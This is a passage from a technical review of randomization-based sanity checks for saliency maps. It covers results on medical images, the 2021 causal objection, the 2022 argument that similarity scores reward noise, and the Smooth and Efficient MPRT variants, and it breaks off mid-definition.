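Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, applied four such criteria to X-rays of the arm and hand showing fractures, metal implants and arthritis. Grad-CAM, the gradient map, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and XRAI passed the sensitivity test, although integrated gradients and XRAI had failed it on both of Arun's data sets. Results on the other criteria were worse. The intersection over union of maps from two networks of different architecture ranged from 0.250 for SmoothGrad to 0.502 for XRAI, compared with 0.613 for agreement between radiologists. Again, no method met all four criteria.

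*Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* added a classification head to pre-trained image networks with frozen weights, so everything the system had learned about the two diseases was in the head. For maps that multiply gradients by activations, randomizing the head reduced the correlation with the original map to nearly zero. LeGrad, a method for vision transformers, was much less sensitive. Randomizing only the last block of the transformer changed the predicted disease in between a third and two thirds of the images, but the maps kept a correlation above 0.93 with the originals. They changed substantially only when the randomization extended to earlier blocks.

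Other studies use the test as one of several checks. *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction* calls passing it the minimum requirement for a saliency method to be measuring the model at all, and adds three other measures on 47 patients, including the share of each map's total saliency that falls inside the lesion. *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques* combines the randomization test with occlusion and noise checks.

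*LAYER*, a study of low back pain, gives a saliency score to each layer of tissue. Randomizing the network significantly reduced the average size of the scores, and the paper concludes that they rely on learned weights. This is weaker evidence than a change in which tissues score highest, because the smaller scores may only reflect smaller random weights.

The label test remains rare in medicine. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) describes it as extremely time-consuming.

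### What is different about medical images

SSIM averages over the whole image, so it can miss a change in a lesion, which is often small but is the only place a doctor cares about. If a lesion covers 2% of an X-ray and the map changes completely only there, the SSIM is still about 0.98. Grad-CAM can also miss small details because its resolution is low. In the chest X-ray study, its grid had 10 by 10 cells, each covering 1% of the picture, which is too coarse for the thin rim of air in many cases of pneumothorax. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a separate comparison of seven saliency methods with human experts on ten conditions visible on X-rays. According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the experts on small findings and those with complex shapes.

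The lungs, ribs and heart are in nearly the same place on every chest X-ray, so maps for two patients can be similar even if the method is working well. This raises the similarity allowed by a pass mark like the one Arun and colleagues used, making the test easier to pass than it would be with photographs of unrelated objects. The shared anatomy also explains why a marking averaged over thousands of patients locates pneumonia better than most saliency maps.

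Contrast is a third difficulty, because a hazy patch of pneumonia has a fainter outline than the ribs in front of it. A method that tends to trace edges will highlight the ribs more than the pneumonia, and a viewer will see a recognizable chest.

Some diseases have no clear location to check a saliency map against. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* had to change the radiology studies' localization criterion for glaucoma, because specialists diagnose it from the patient's history and several tests, and cannot easily mark the relevant part of a retinal image. For such diseases, a randomization test may be one of the few checks available. Many medical networks also have a single output, such as the probability of pneumonia, so one cannot compare the maps for two classes.

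### Should a failed test bar a map from the clinic?

The LeGrad result is the clearest argument for a bar. A doctor using a map to decide whether to believe a diagnosis would have seen almost the same map after the diagnosis changed, so it would support any answer the network gave. Doctors are unlikely to notice this by eye, and Arun and colleagues mention a study in which ophthalmologists and optometrists rated guided backpropagation highly.

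The opposing view is that a radiologist mostly wants to know where to look. The radiologist can check a highlighted spot against the X-ray, and if a method reliably finds lesions in new patients, its insensitivity to the top layers does no harm. Adebayo and colleagues point to a system that used guided backpropagation to find shadows in ultrasound images, a task for which local image features may be enough. Sixt and colleagues make a similar allowance for maps of Alzheimer's disease. How well a map localizes a lesion can also provide some information about the network. In the CSFINet study, patients whose maps were more concentrated on the lesion tended to have better segmentations (rank correlation 0.405).

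This argument can justify a method that fails the randomization test, but only if the method is good at localization. In the chest X-ray study, seven of the eight methods could not beat an average marking, and all eight did worse than a network trained for localization. There is little reason to use a saliency map instead of such a network if experts have already outlined lesions, and without those outlines nobody can verify that the map localizes well.

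A correct explanation can even score badly on localization. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A network may learn to recognize the tube instead of the disease. An accurate map would then highlight the tube, which lies mostly outside the area the experts marked, and its low score would obscure the fact that it had revealed a fault the hospital needs to know about. A method that ignores the network's weights is useless for finding such faults, so failing a randomization test should rule it out for this purpose, unless it failed by only 0.01 on one similarity measure.

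Passing a randomization test is not enough to justify clinical use either. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* calls it a weak guarantee, since no veterinary specialist had checked whether the maps fell on lesions. Even a good map may not help the person reading it. Arun and colleagues cite research in which saliency maps gave clinicians no improvement over the network's prediction alone. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, surgeons gave saliency maps the lowest average rating of the explanations they tried, and one complained that the maps do not show whether the system is confident. *Applications of artificial intelligence in non–small cell lung cancer* recommends measuring whether clinicians make better decisions faster with an explanation, which randomization tests and localization scores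 cannot establish.

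## The 2021 argument that the test images decide the result

The shared anatomy in chest X-rays can make two saliency maps similar even if the method works well. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) makes a related objection to the digits and photographs that Adebayo and colleagues used in 2018. Most of those images show a single centred object, which the label names. A correct map for the trained network should mark that object, but the map for a random network may mark it too, so the two maps can be similar even if the method depends on the weights.

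Yona and Greenfeld presented the paper at a NeurIPS workshop on debugging with explainable AI. They considered only the parameter randomization test and only two methods, the gradient map and guided backpropagation. They chose these two because the methods are so alike, yet only the gradient map had passed in 2018.

The objection assumes that random networks respond to objects, and Cao and Wu's measurements support this. Their random networks could also pick out several objects in one picture. A picture with two objects, only one of which determines the label, should therefore distinguish the trained network from the random one.

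The gradient passed the randomization tests in 2018 on the same networks and images. If a single centred object were enough to make any sound method's maps similar, the gradient maps should have been similar too. Yona and Greenfeld do not explain why the choice of images would affect only one of the two methods.

### The causal graph

Yona and Greenfeld restated the test as a causal question about whether replacing a trained network with a random one changes the map. They drew a causal graph, with arrows running from causes to their effects, that connects the task $T$ (a set of images with labels), the image $X$, the network $M$ (trained or random) and the map $S$.

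- $M \to S$ and $X \to S$, because the map depends on the network and on the image.
- $T \to M$, because the trained network learned its weights from the task.
- $T \to X$, because the tester takes the image from the same task.

Besides the direct arrow from network to map, the graph contains a second route, $M \leftarrow T \rightarrow X \rightarrow S$. Statisticians call this a back-door path. Such paths can mislead: a drug may look harmful if doctors give it mostly to the sickest patients, because the illness affects both who takes the drug and who dies. The usual remedy is to compare patients who are equally ill. Yona and Greenfeld likewise compare the two networks within each task and then average over tasks:

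$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x;M_t) - S(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

Here $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is the random network, and the last factor is the probability that image $x$ came from task $t$. A method fails only if $\Lambda(x)$ is about zero. The 2018 test is the special case that includes only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

A small example shows how the average works. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks. One is to name an MNIST digit, and the other is to decide whether the lower half of a digit is missing, which is true of half the images in that task. A complete digit is then twice as likely to come from the first task, so the weights are ⅔ and ⅓. Let a map consist of two scores, for the upper and lower half of the digit. If the random network and the digit-naming network both give (0.5, 0.5), and the missing-half network gives (0, 1), then

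$$\Lambda = \tfrac23\,(0,\,0) + \tfrac13\,(-0.5,\,0.5) \approx (-0.17,\,0.17)$$

The method passes even though its map did not change at all on the natural task. Changes in the maps on a single task are enough for a method to pass, unless differences cancel.

The graph does not quite support the charge of confounding, however. The back-door path runs through the image, and the tester blocks it by giving both networks the same image. The effect of swapping the networks can still be large for one task and small for another, so a result on MNIST may not hold elsewhere. Yona and Greenfeld also call the choice of tasks a form of selection bias, which describes the problem better. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, found that the results of other ways of scoring saliency maps also did not always carry over from one data set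 to another.

In a later causal study, *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2022) used 30,000 small convolutional networks with randomly chosen training settings. They measured how strongly each setting affected the networks' predictions and saliency maps for the same images. The predictions influenced the maps less in the most accurate networks than in weaker ones. The study covered the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM, but not guided backpropagation.

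### Three designed tasks

Yona and Greenfeld then built tasks for which they knew in advance which part of the image a correct map should mark.

| Images | What the network learned to answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, half of them with the lower half deleted | Is part of the digit missing? | perfect |
| MNIST digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added | One network: which shape? Another: which digit? | 0.99 each |
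| Pairs of TinyImageNet photographs (64 by 64 pixels) | Which class is the photograph from the first group? | about 0.77 |

In the first experiment, they gave complete digits to the missing-half network and to a random one, and the two guided backpropagation maps clearly differed. (The text of the paper says the lower half was deleted, but a figure caption says the upper half.) In the second, both methods marked the added shape for the network that had learned shapes and the digit for the network that had learned digits. The second experiment is better evidence than a comparison with a random network, because both networks had learned something and each map fitted what its network had learned.

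For the third experiment, they split ten classes into two groups. The first included espresso, banana and acorn, and the second included baboon, payphone and wok. Each image combined one photograph from each group in random positions, and the label was always the class from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 pre-trained on ImageNet. For an espresso paired with a baboon, the fine-tuned network's maps marked only the espresso. Maps from a ResNet18 with random weights and from the pre-trained network without fine-tuning marked both photographs.

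The evidence consists of example images, with no similarity scores. In the last experiment, the fine-tuned network was wrong on nearly a quarter of the test pairs. Because the maps explain the true label, some of them may explain an answer that the network did not give.

Yona and Greenfeld concluded that both methods pass the revised test, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. They kept the principle that nobody should debug a network with a method whose output doesn't depend on the network, but thought the test might be too weak to tell existing methods apart. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), which proposes changes to the test, starts from the same principle.

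Chaszczewicz accepted the objection. On this view, a failed test shows only that the network's architecture is strong enough to produce convincing pictures for some combinations of method and task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* also reports the objection, but wrongly lists the plain gradient among the methods that failed in 2018.

### What retraining the early layers explains

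The experiments and the corrected 2018 results both show that guided backpropagation can depend on a network's weights. Yona and Greenfeld did not test the remaining criticism, that the map hardly depends on the later layers. They compared fully trained networks with fully random ones and never randomized the later layers alone.

Their tasks also favoured guided backpropagation, which does respond to a network's early layers. They write that they tailored the tasks so that these layers would differ between a trained network and an untrained one. The shape network and the digit network, for example, shared no layers, so each could learn to suppress the irrelevant object long before its output layer.

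Without such retraining, guided backpropagation did not separate the cat from the dog in Selvaraju and colleagues' photograph, probably because the lower layers of an ImageNet network have to keep information about both animals. In the espresso task, the baboon never affects the label, so fine-tuning can train the lower layers to discard it. The 2021 results are therefore compatible with the finding that guided backpropagation's map for VGG-16 stays the same when the last layer is randomized.

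To separate the two explanations, a tester could keep every layer of the pre-trained ResNet18 fixed and train only a new output layer on the photograph pairs. Based on earlier results, guided backpropagation should then mark both photographs. If it still marked only the espresso, it would depend more on the last layer than those results suggest. A tester could also train one network on digits and shapes together, with shared layers and two output layers, and compare the maps for the two answers.

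The software fault may also explain part of the contrast. Yona and Greenfeld rely on the 2018 paper for guided backpropagation's failure on ordinary MNIST, and that paper's maps for fully random networks came from the faulty program. A fair comparison would use the same correct software for the natural and the designed task and report how much the map changes in each.

### Designed tasks in other studies

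Two years earlier, guided backpropagation had performed poorly in a similar experiment. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks onto photographs of scenes and trained ResNet-50 networks to name the scene. They fine-tuned every layer, as the argument about early layers requires.

They controlled how useful a dog was as a clue. In one version, a dog appeared in every bamboo forest and in no other scene. Removing it cut the network's accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. In another version, dogs appeared in all ten kinds of scene, so they didn't help identify any of them. Removing them changed the accuracy only from 95% to 93%. A good map should give the dog a lower score as it becomes less useful. Grad-CAM's maps followed this pattern closely, but guided backpropagation's barely changed and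 always showed the dog's outline.

Yang and Kim also adjusted a dog-shaped patch until adding it to a scene left the network's logits almost unchanged. The guided backpropagation map still highlighted the dog clearly. The dog is irrelevant to the task, like the baboon in the espresso task, so the two studies' results conflict on how guided backpropagation treats irrelevant objects. Yang and Kim's evidence is stronger because they scored their maps over many images.

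In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) also found that saliency maps can mark areas irrelevant to the network's answer. Each image had two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block held a digit, 0 or 1, and the other held a fixed square pattern. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed the answer. Yet the gradient, guided backpropagation and the other methods they tried marked both blocks. When the digit was always on top, the maps marked only the digit.

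They attribute this to feature leakage, in which a map also marks places where the digit appears in other images. A linear model shows how it can arise. If $f(x) = w \cdot x_{\text{top}} + w \cdot x_{\text{bottom}}$, the gradient is $w$ in both blocks, wherever the digit is. The gradient is correct as a slope, because drawing a digit in the other block would change the output, but it is misleading as an explanation of what the network used in this image. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered to mislead a network, gave maps that marked only the digit.

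These results support Yona and Greenfeld's broader claim that the choice of task affects a test's outcome, but they weaken the claim that guided backpropagation is accurate whenever the correct map is known. The position of the relevant part was random in both tasks, yet the method marked the correct object in the espresso task and both blocks in the digit task, where only one was relevant.

### When the known correct map is wrong

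A designed task is useful only if the network relies on the part of the image its designer intended. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, checked an earlier data set of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. Its designers had said that a correct map should mark only the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on it could do well using the background, the animal, or both, so no single map was known to be correct.

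A network can also rely on the absence of a feature. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have a watermark at the bottom, a network may classify an image as negative because the top is empty, and a map that marks the empty top is then right. The same problem affects two of Yona and Greenfeld's tasks. In one, the evidence that half a digit is missing is a blank area. In the other, when a network classifies an image as having no added shape, there is no shape for the map to mark.

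Zhou and colleagues' remedy has two steps. They first assign the labels at random, so that the original picture contains no information about them, and then add a mark that depends on the new label. A network with high accuracy must be using the mark. They count as correct any area that a mark could have changed, whether or not it is present in the image. For the set $F$ of these pixels, the score is the share of the map's total that falls inside it:

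$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

They trained 100 networks on photographs of birds with added watermarks, blurring and other changes, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. The share should have been close to 100% for these 70 networks, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP, which treats the input's features as players in a game and divides the output among them, did best. When the marked area covered 40% of the picture, its share averaged 69%, compared with 40% for a random map. The five methods did not include guided backpropagation.

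In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) varied how complicated the network's reasoning was. Their images contained a letter, a large box and a small box on a black background. In the simplest tasks, the answer depended on one object, such as whether the large box was present. In harder ones, the network had to check for one object to know which other object mattered. They confirmed that each network followed the intended rule by testing it on new images that differed in only one object.

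Ten saliency methods did reasonably well on average with the simple rules, though each failed in some cases. With the complex rules, none reached an overlap of 0.5 with the correct area, and the maps for networks that followed different rules became hard to tell apart by eye. A later benchmark, *AttributionLab* (2023), also uses fully synthetic images and networks and acknowledges that such settings may look primitive compared with real photographs.

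## The 2022 argument that the test rewards noise

Yona and Greenfeld blamed the test images for guided backpropagation's failure. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, blamed the way testers turn similarity scores into a ranking of methods. They started from a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation and LRP keep much of their maps when random weights replace the trained ones, which had counted against both methods since 2018. Yet blurring the regions they mark lowers the network's confidence faster than blurring those marked by gradient-based maps.

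### Two tests, opposite rankings

Both tests used the first 1,000 images of the ImageNet validation set and three trained networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. The blurring test measures faithfulness. For each map, Binder and colleagues took the 30 square regions with the highest average score, replaced them one at a time with blurred versions, and recorded the class probability after each step. A steeper fall in probability indicates a more faithful map. They ran the test with regions 8 pixels wide and again with regions 15 pixels wide. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, the 30 regions cover at most about 4% of the area at the smaller size and 13% at the larger. Blurring removes texture but keeps local colours, so the altered image differs less from the network's training images than one with patches of random colours.

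They randomized the same networks from the output layer down and measured the SSIM between maps. They divided each map by the square root of its average squared score. The 2018 test had divided by the map's largest value, which depends on a single pixel and tends to grow with the size of the map.

Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better in the blurring test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, but these three gradient-based methods did better in the randomization test. Binder and colleagues found this surprising because the tests are so similar, differing in whether they disturb the image or the weights. They gave two explanations, one about the similarity score and one about the randomization itself.

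### Why pure noise gets the best score

SSIM multiplies a factor for brightness by one for contrast and pattern. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), by Jim Nilsson and Tomas Akenine-Möller, treats the second as two factors, variance and correlation. Without the small constant, they are

$$\frac{2\sigma_A\sigma_B}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{AB}}{\sigma_A\sigma_B}$$

If the maps are unrelated, the covariance $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero, which makes the SSIM zero whatever the brightness. Binder and colleagues proved that, among pairs of maps whose covariance is not negative, a pair with zero covariance has the lowest expected absolute SSIM. With the constants included, that minimum is at most

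$$\frac{c_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2}$$

For scores between 0 and 1, the usual constant is $c_2 = 0.0009$. If both patches have a variance of 0.04, the SSIM of two unrelated maps is then at most 0.011. Since a low SSIM is a good result on the test, a method that returned random numbers would get nearly the best possible score.

Other measures have the same weakness. Spearman correlation is 0 for unrelated maps. The mean squared difference, where a higher value means more change, equals $2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[AB]$ after the scaling described above, so it is about 2 for unrelated maps with averages near zero. The gradient and integrated gradients scored close to 2 in the experiments.

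Random numbers could already pass the 2018 test, but the 2022 argument is that noise also distorts comparisons between methods that carry information. Suppose one method draws the same pattern whatever the weights are and adds fresh noise with nine times the pattern's variance. Its maps before and after randomization have a correlation of $1/(1+9) = 0.1$. A second method adds no noise, and half the variance of its pattern changes with the weights, so its correlation is 0.5. The test ranks the first method higher because its correlation is lower, even though its pattern doesn't depend on the weights.

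In the published conference version, Binder and colleagues also warn that developers who tune a method's settings to do well on the randomization test may end up choosing noisier maps.

### How noisy are gradient maps?

Binder and colleagues rely on earlier work about training for the claim that gradients resemble noise. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with a single number as input and 200 ReLUs in each layer, gave the networks random weights, and computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Neighbouring inputs had similar slopes when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the slopes looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

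The slope is a sum over all paths through active units. Suppose each of two inputs activates half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are active for both. Then half of the units active for the first input are also active for the second. After $L$ layers the two inputs share only $1/2^L$ of their active paths, and this is also the correlation between their slopes. For ten layers it is about 0.001.

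This support is weaker than it seems, for three reasons. The theorem compares the derivative at different inputs, while a saliency map holds the derivatives for many pixels of one input. The theorem also assumes random starting weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected the effect to lessen during training. Skip connections also counteract the effect. In a network with skip connections and batch normalization, a step that rescales each layer's values, the correlation falls only with the square root of the depth and is still about 0.1 at 100 layers. All three networks in the 2022 experiments have connections that bypass layers.

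*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), which shares two authors with the 2022 paper, tested the argument more directly. It averaged each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the photograph before comparing it with the map for the randomized network, this time randomizing from the input upwards. The SSIM of the gradient-based methods rose strongly, while that of guided backpropagation and LRP with the $z^+$-rule barely changed. Noise had therefore made the gradient maps seem more sensitive to randomization than they were, as Binder and colleagues had argued. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet18. On this evidence, noise accounts for about a tenth of the gap, though averaging may not remove all of it.

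"Noise" is also a debatable name for the speckle in a gradient map. The map is the exact derivative of the logit, so when the speckle changes, the network's slopes have changed too. Binder and colleagues call the speckle noise because the gradient in deep networks varies rapidly and has little to do with the prediction. That is a good reason to doubt that a gradient map is useful, but the map still correctly shows how the logit responds to very small changes in the input.

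### What survives when the top layers are random

The second explanation is that top-down randomization changes less than it appears to. The network's output is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the untouched lower layers and $g$ is the randomized upper layers. If $\phi$ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel, whatever weights $g$ has. An accurate map must therefore give the pixel a score near zero both before and after randomization.

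Binder and colleagues illustrated this with a trained VGG-16, randomizing the layers above the twelfth five times. They computed LRP maps for photographs of a tench (a fish), a golf ball and a church. Faces, fingers, the outline of the fish and the flagstick stayed prominent in the maps, while the lake, skin and grass stayed blank. A map of the total activation at layer 12, which does not depend on any class, had a similar pattern.

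Such shared blank areas can greatly raise similarity if the tester takes absolute values. By the formula for shared zeros, two maps that have the same blank half but are otherwise unrelated have an unsigned rank correlation of about 0.86. This effect mostly disappears with signed scores. Real networks seldom ignore a pixel entirely, so the argument applies better to faint regions than to exact zeros.

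Skip connections preserve more of the signal when a layer is randomized, because each block in a residual network adds an unaltered copy of its input to the output of its weighted layers. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of a ResNet-34 and compared its 1,000 logits before and after. The two sets were clearly correlated, so the network's answers were still similar and an accurate map should have stayed similar too. They then used LRP to separate the scores that passed through the skip connection from those that passed through the weighted layers in a block near the output. The skip connection's scores hardly changed, while those from the weighted layers changed a lot but were too small to alter the total much.

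This part of the argument applies to the test that randomizes one layer at a time. The cascade first randomizes the layer that produces the logits, so the new logits are unrelated to the old ones, with or without skip connections. Adebayo and colleagues also randomized all the weights at once, which leaves no trained $\phi$ to keep the lake blank in the saliency map.

The third thing to survive is the dominance of strong activations. Take one neuron in the first randomized layer. Some of its inputs are large and the others small, with every large one at least $K$ times any small one. The neuron's weights are now random, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0. Each group's total contribution is then also normal with mean 0, and its variance is proportional to the sum of the squared inputs. The ratio of two such totals follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails.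 If the large group's total is positive, the probability that the small group's total exceeds it is

$$P = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\gamma, \qquad \gamma \le \frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\frac{\text{number of small inputs}}{\text{number of large inputs}}}$$

For a tenfold gap and groups of equal size, $\gamma$ is at most 0.1 and the probability is at most 3.2%. The published theorem leaves out the condition that the large group's total is positive, but its proof requires it. The probability that both totals are positive and the small group's is larger is half as large, at most 1.6%.

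| Gap $K$ | Equal groups | Nine small inputs for each large one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40% |
| 3 | 10% | 25% |
| 10 | 3% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 1% |

The bound is strong only if the gaps in real networks are wide. Binder and colleagues measured activations in their three networks on 1,000 images, compared the largest 5% to 15% in each layer with the smallest 10% to 50%, and found low probabilities. In most layers of ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, at least 30% of the activations were zero, and a zero activation contributes nothing whatever the weights are.

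The theorem covers only one neuron. Extending it to a whole map requires that an input contributing more to a neuron also gets a larger score. Binder and colleagues proved this property for gradient times input, for Shapley values (the game-theoretic shares behind SHAP) and for a family of LRP rules. They did not prove it for guided backpropagation, the method whose failure in 2018 started the dispute. Its rule passes back weights without multiplying them by activations. They report that its maps still behave as the theorem would suggest.

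### The faults of the blurring test

In their 2022 argument, Binder and colleagues treat the blurring test as more trustworthy than the randomization test. They concede that it is imperfect, because the altered photographs are partly implausible and there are many ways to alter them. They also had a stake in the comparison, since Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek were among the inventors of LRP, and five of the paper's six authors had published the region-hiding test on which the blurring test is modelled. Neither fact affects the proofs, but both are reasons to ask how far the blurring results hold under other tests.

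Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images are unfamiliar to it. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5%, but one trained from scratch on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. They therefore retrained the network each time they removed the pixels that a method ranked highest. By this test, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than a random choice of pixels. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) repeated the procedure on CIFAR-10. Removing the pixels ranked highest by guided backpropagation or integrated gradients did not lower accuracy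 until 70% were gone, whereas removing those ranked highest by Grad-CAM lowered it sooner.

Retraining has its own drawback, since the new network may learn to use clues that the original ignored. Still, guided backpropagation's advantage over the gradient did not appear in either study.

Blurring may also favour guided backpropagation. It removes most of the detail from a patch of feathers but barely changes a patch of clear sky. A map that traces edges will therefore pick the patches that blurring changes most, whether or not the map reflects the network. Hooker and colleagues included an edge filter among their controls for this kind of reason, but the 2022 comparison has no such control. If an edge filter also beat the gradient in the blurring test, guided backpropagation's good score would be little evidence that its maps reflect the network.

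The evidence for LRP is firmer. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked methods under 40 ways of hiding parts of an image, varying the filling, the number of regions and the network. Hiding the most important parts first produced 17 different rankings, and hiding the least important first produced 23. They combined the two orders by measuring the gap between the curves, which cut the number of rankings to seven. A random map gets 0 on this combined score. LRP reached 0.35, the absolute gradient 0.25 and integrated gradients 0.23, or 0.24 with absolute values. Gradient times input scored 0.05 with signed values and 0.19 with absolute values, so averaging signed scores over a region can by itself make a gradient method look poor. Blücher and colleagues did not test guided backpropagation.

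The size of the hidden parts and what fills them can also change which method scores best. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review that shares four authors with the 2022 paper, removed single pixels and filled the gaps from their surroundings. Integrated gradients produced by far the steepest initial drop, ahead of LRP, but the drop then stalled. The review links the early drop to adversarial examples, since removing a few well-chosen pixels can mislead a network without hiding the object.

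### Which failures the argument excuses

Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test, that changing a network's weights should change its predictions and therefore the explanation. In the conference version, they propose using the similarity score only to check whether randomization affects a map at all, not to choose between methods. They also suggest excluding pixels to which the network does not respond and scores that pass through skip connections, but note that such corrections have to fit each architecture.

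The argument undermines one common inference from the 2018 results, that the gradient explains a network better than LRP because its SSIM falls further. It especially helps methods whose maps change partly, such as LRP-γ, because it gives a reason to expect some remaining similarity.

The 2022 argument is a much weaker defense of guided backpropagation. Surviving activations and ignored pixels can explain why two maps resemble each other, but not why the guided backpropagation maps for VGG-16 stayed identical when Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer. VGG-16 has no skip connections to carry the original prediction past that layer. The argument also doesn't affect the theorem about shrinking cones, which depends on neither random weights nor a similarity measure. And randomization can't explain why maps for "cat" and "dog" look the same, because both come from a single trained network.

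The disagreement between the two tests may have a simpler explanation. The blurring test measures which regions support the network's answer, and most ImageNet photographs show one main object. A method that finds the foreground will do well on this test even if it would mark the same places for any other class, as Mahendran and Vedaldi's segmentation experiment suggested in 2016. The same method will do badly when a tester randomizes the layers that choose the class, so both results can be right. Running the blurring test once for each class on pictures with two objects would show whether this is the reason.

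Asking only whether a saliency map changes also does little to distinguish methods unless the tester applies the test layer by layer. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, every method's maps changed to some degree under randomization, including those from guided backpropagation, so every method passes. Guided backpropagation fails only when the test is applied to the last layers.

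Later papers have accepted the objection only in part. Sarpong and Commey call the test necessary but not sufficient, yet still require that a map change "substantially", which Binder and colleagues disputed. *Playing the network backward* cites Binder and colleagues to justify leaving out SSIM, but keeps rank correlation, to which their proof applies equally. *Hidden Monotonicity* acknowledges the shortcomings of top-down randomization but still interprets lower similarity as stronger dependence on the learned weights.

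## Repaired versions of the parameter test, 2023 to 2026

Binder and colleagues wanted testers to stop ranking saliency methods by similarity scores. Two of them, Leander Weber and Sebastian Lapuschkin, then helped try to repair the test so that it could still rank methods. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) proposed two variants of the test, which they call the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT), in the NeurIPS workshop paper *Sanity Checks Revisited*. A longer paper, *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, followed in May 2024. Smooth MPRT averages out noise in the maps before comparing them, and Efficient MPRT uses no similarity measures. The group also randomized the layers from the input upward, in case strong activations from trained lower layers had kept the maps from changing.

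### Smooth MPRT

Smooth MPRT reduces the speckle in both maps before it compares them:

1. Make $N$ copies of the photograph, each with fresh random noise added.
2. Compute the method's map for every copy with the trained network, and average the maps.
3. Randomize one layer, compute maps for the same copies, and average those.
4. Measure the similarity of the two averages, then randomize the next layer and repeat.

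Let $e_i$ be the map for copy $i$ from the trained network, $\hat e_{l,i}$ the map after randomization has reached layer $l$, and $\rho$ the similarity measure, here SSIM. The score is

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \rho\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i,\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat e_{l,i}\Big)$$

As in the original test, a low score is a good result.

In the earlier example, noise with nine times the pattern's variance lowered the correlation to 0.1 for a method that ignores the weights, so it ranked above a better method whose correlation was 0.5. If the noise differs from copy to copy, averaging 50 maps divides its variance by 50. The correlation then becomes $1/(1+9/50) \approx 0.85$, and the method that ignores the weights ranks below the better one.

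Hedström and colleagues tried 1, 20, 50 and 300 copies. The scores changed steeply up to 50 and little afterwards, so they recommend 50, which requires 50 times as many maps as the original test. The noise level is less clear, because they give it as $0.2/(x_{\max}-x_{\min})$, but the SmoothGrad rule they cite fixes the ratio $\sigma/(x_{\max}-x_{\min})$. For an image whose values span 4 units, a setting of 0.2 gives a standard deviation of 0.05 under their formula and 0.8 under SmoothGrad's.

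For the gradient map, Smooth MPRT's averaging step is exactly SmoothGrad, so the score describes a map that someone using the plain gradient never sees. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge that noisiness may be a property of the method, and that removing it could give unrepresentative results. The noise may also carry information. According to *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-Off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels, and methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother but less faithful maps. Smooth MPRT is useful for estimating how much of a method's good score came from noise, but it is a poor basis for choosing a method whose maps people will use unsmoothed.

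### Efficient MPRT

Efficient MPRT computes only two maps per image, one from the trained network and one from the fully random network. It measures how evenly each map's scores are spread over their range, without comparing the maps pixel by pixel. It then tests whether the scores are spread more evenly after randomization.

The procedure sorts a map's scores into $B$ bins and finds the share $p_i$ of pixels in each bin. The entropy of the map is

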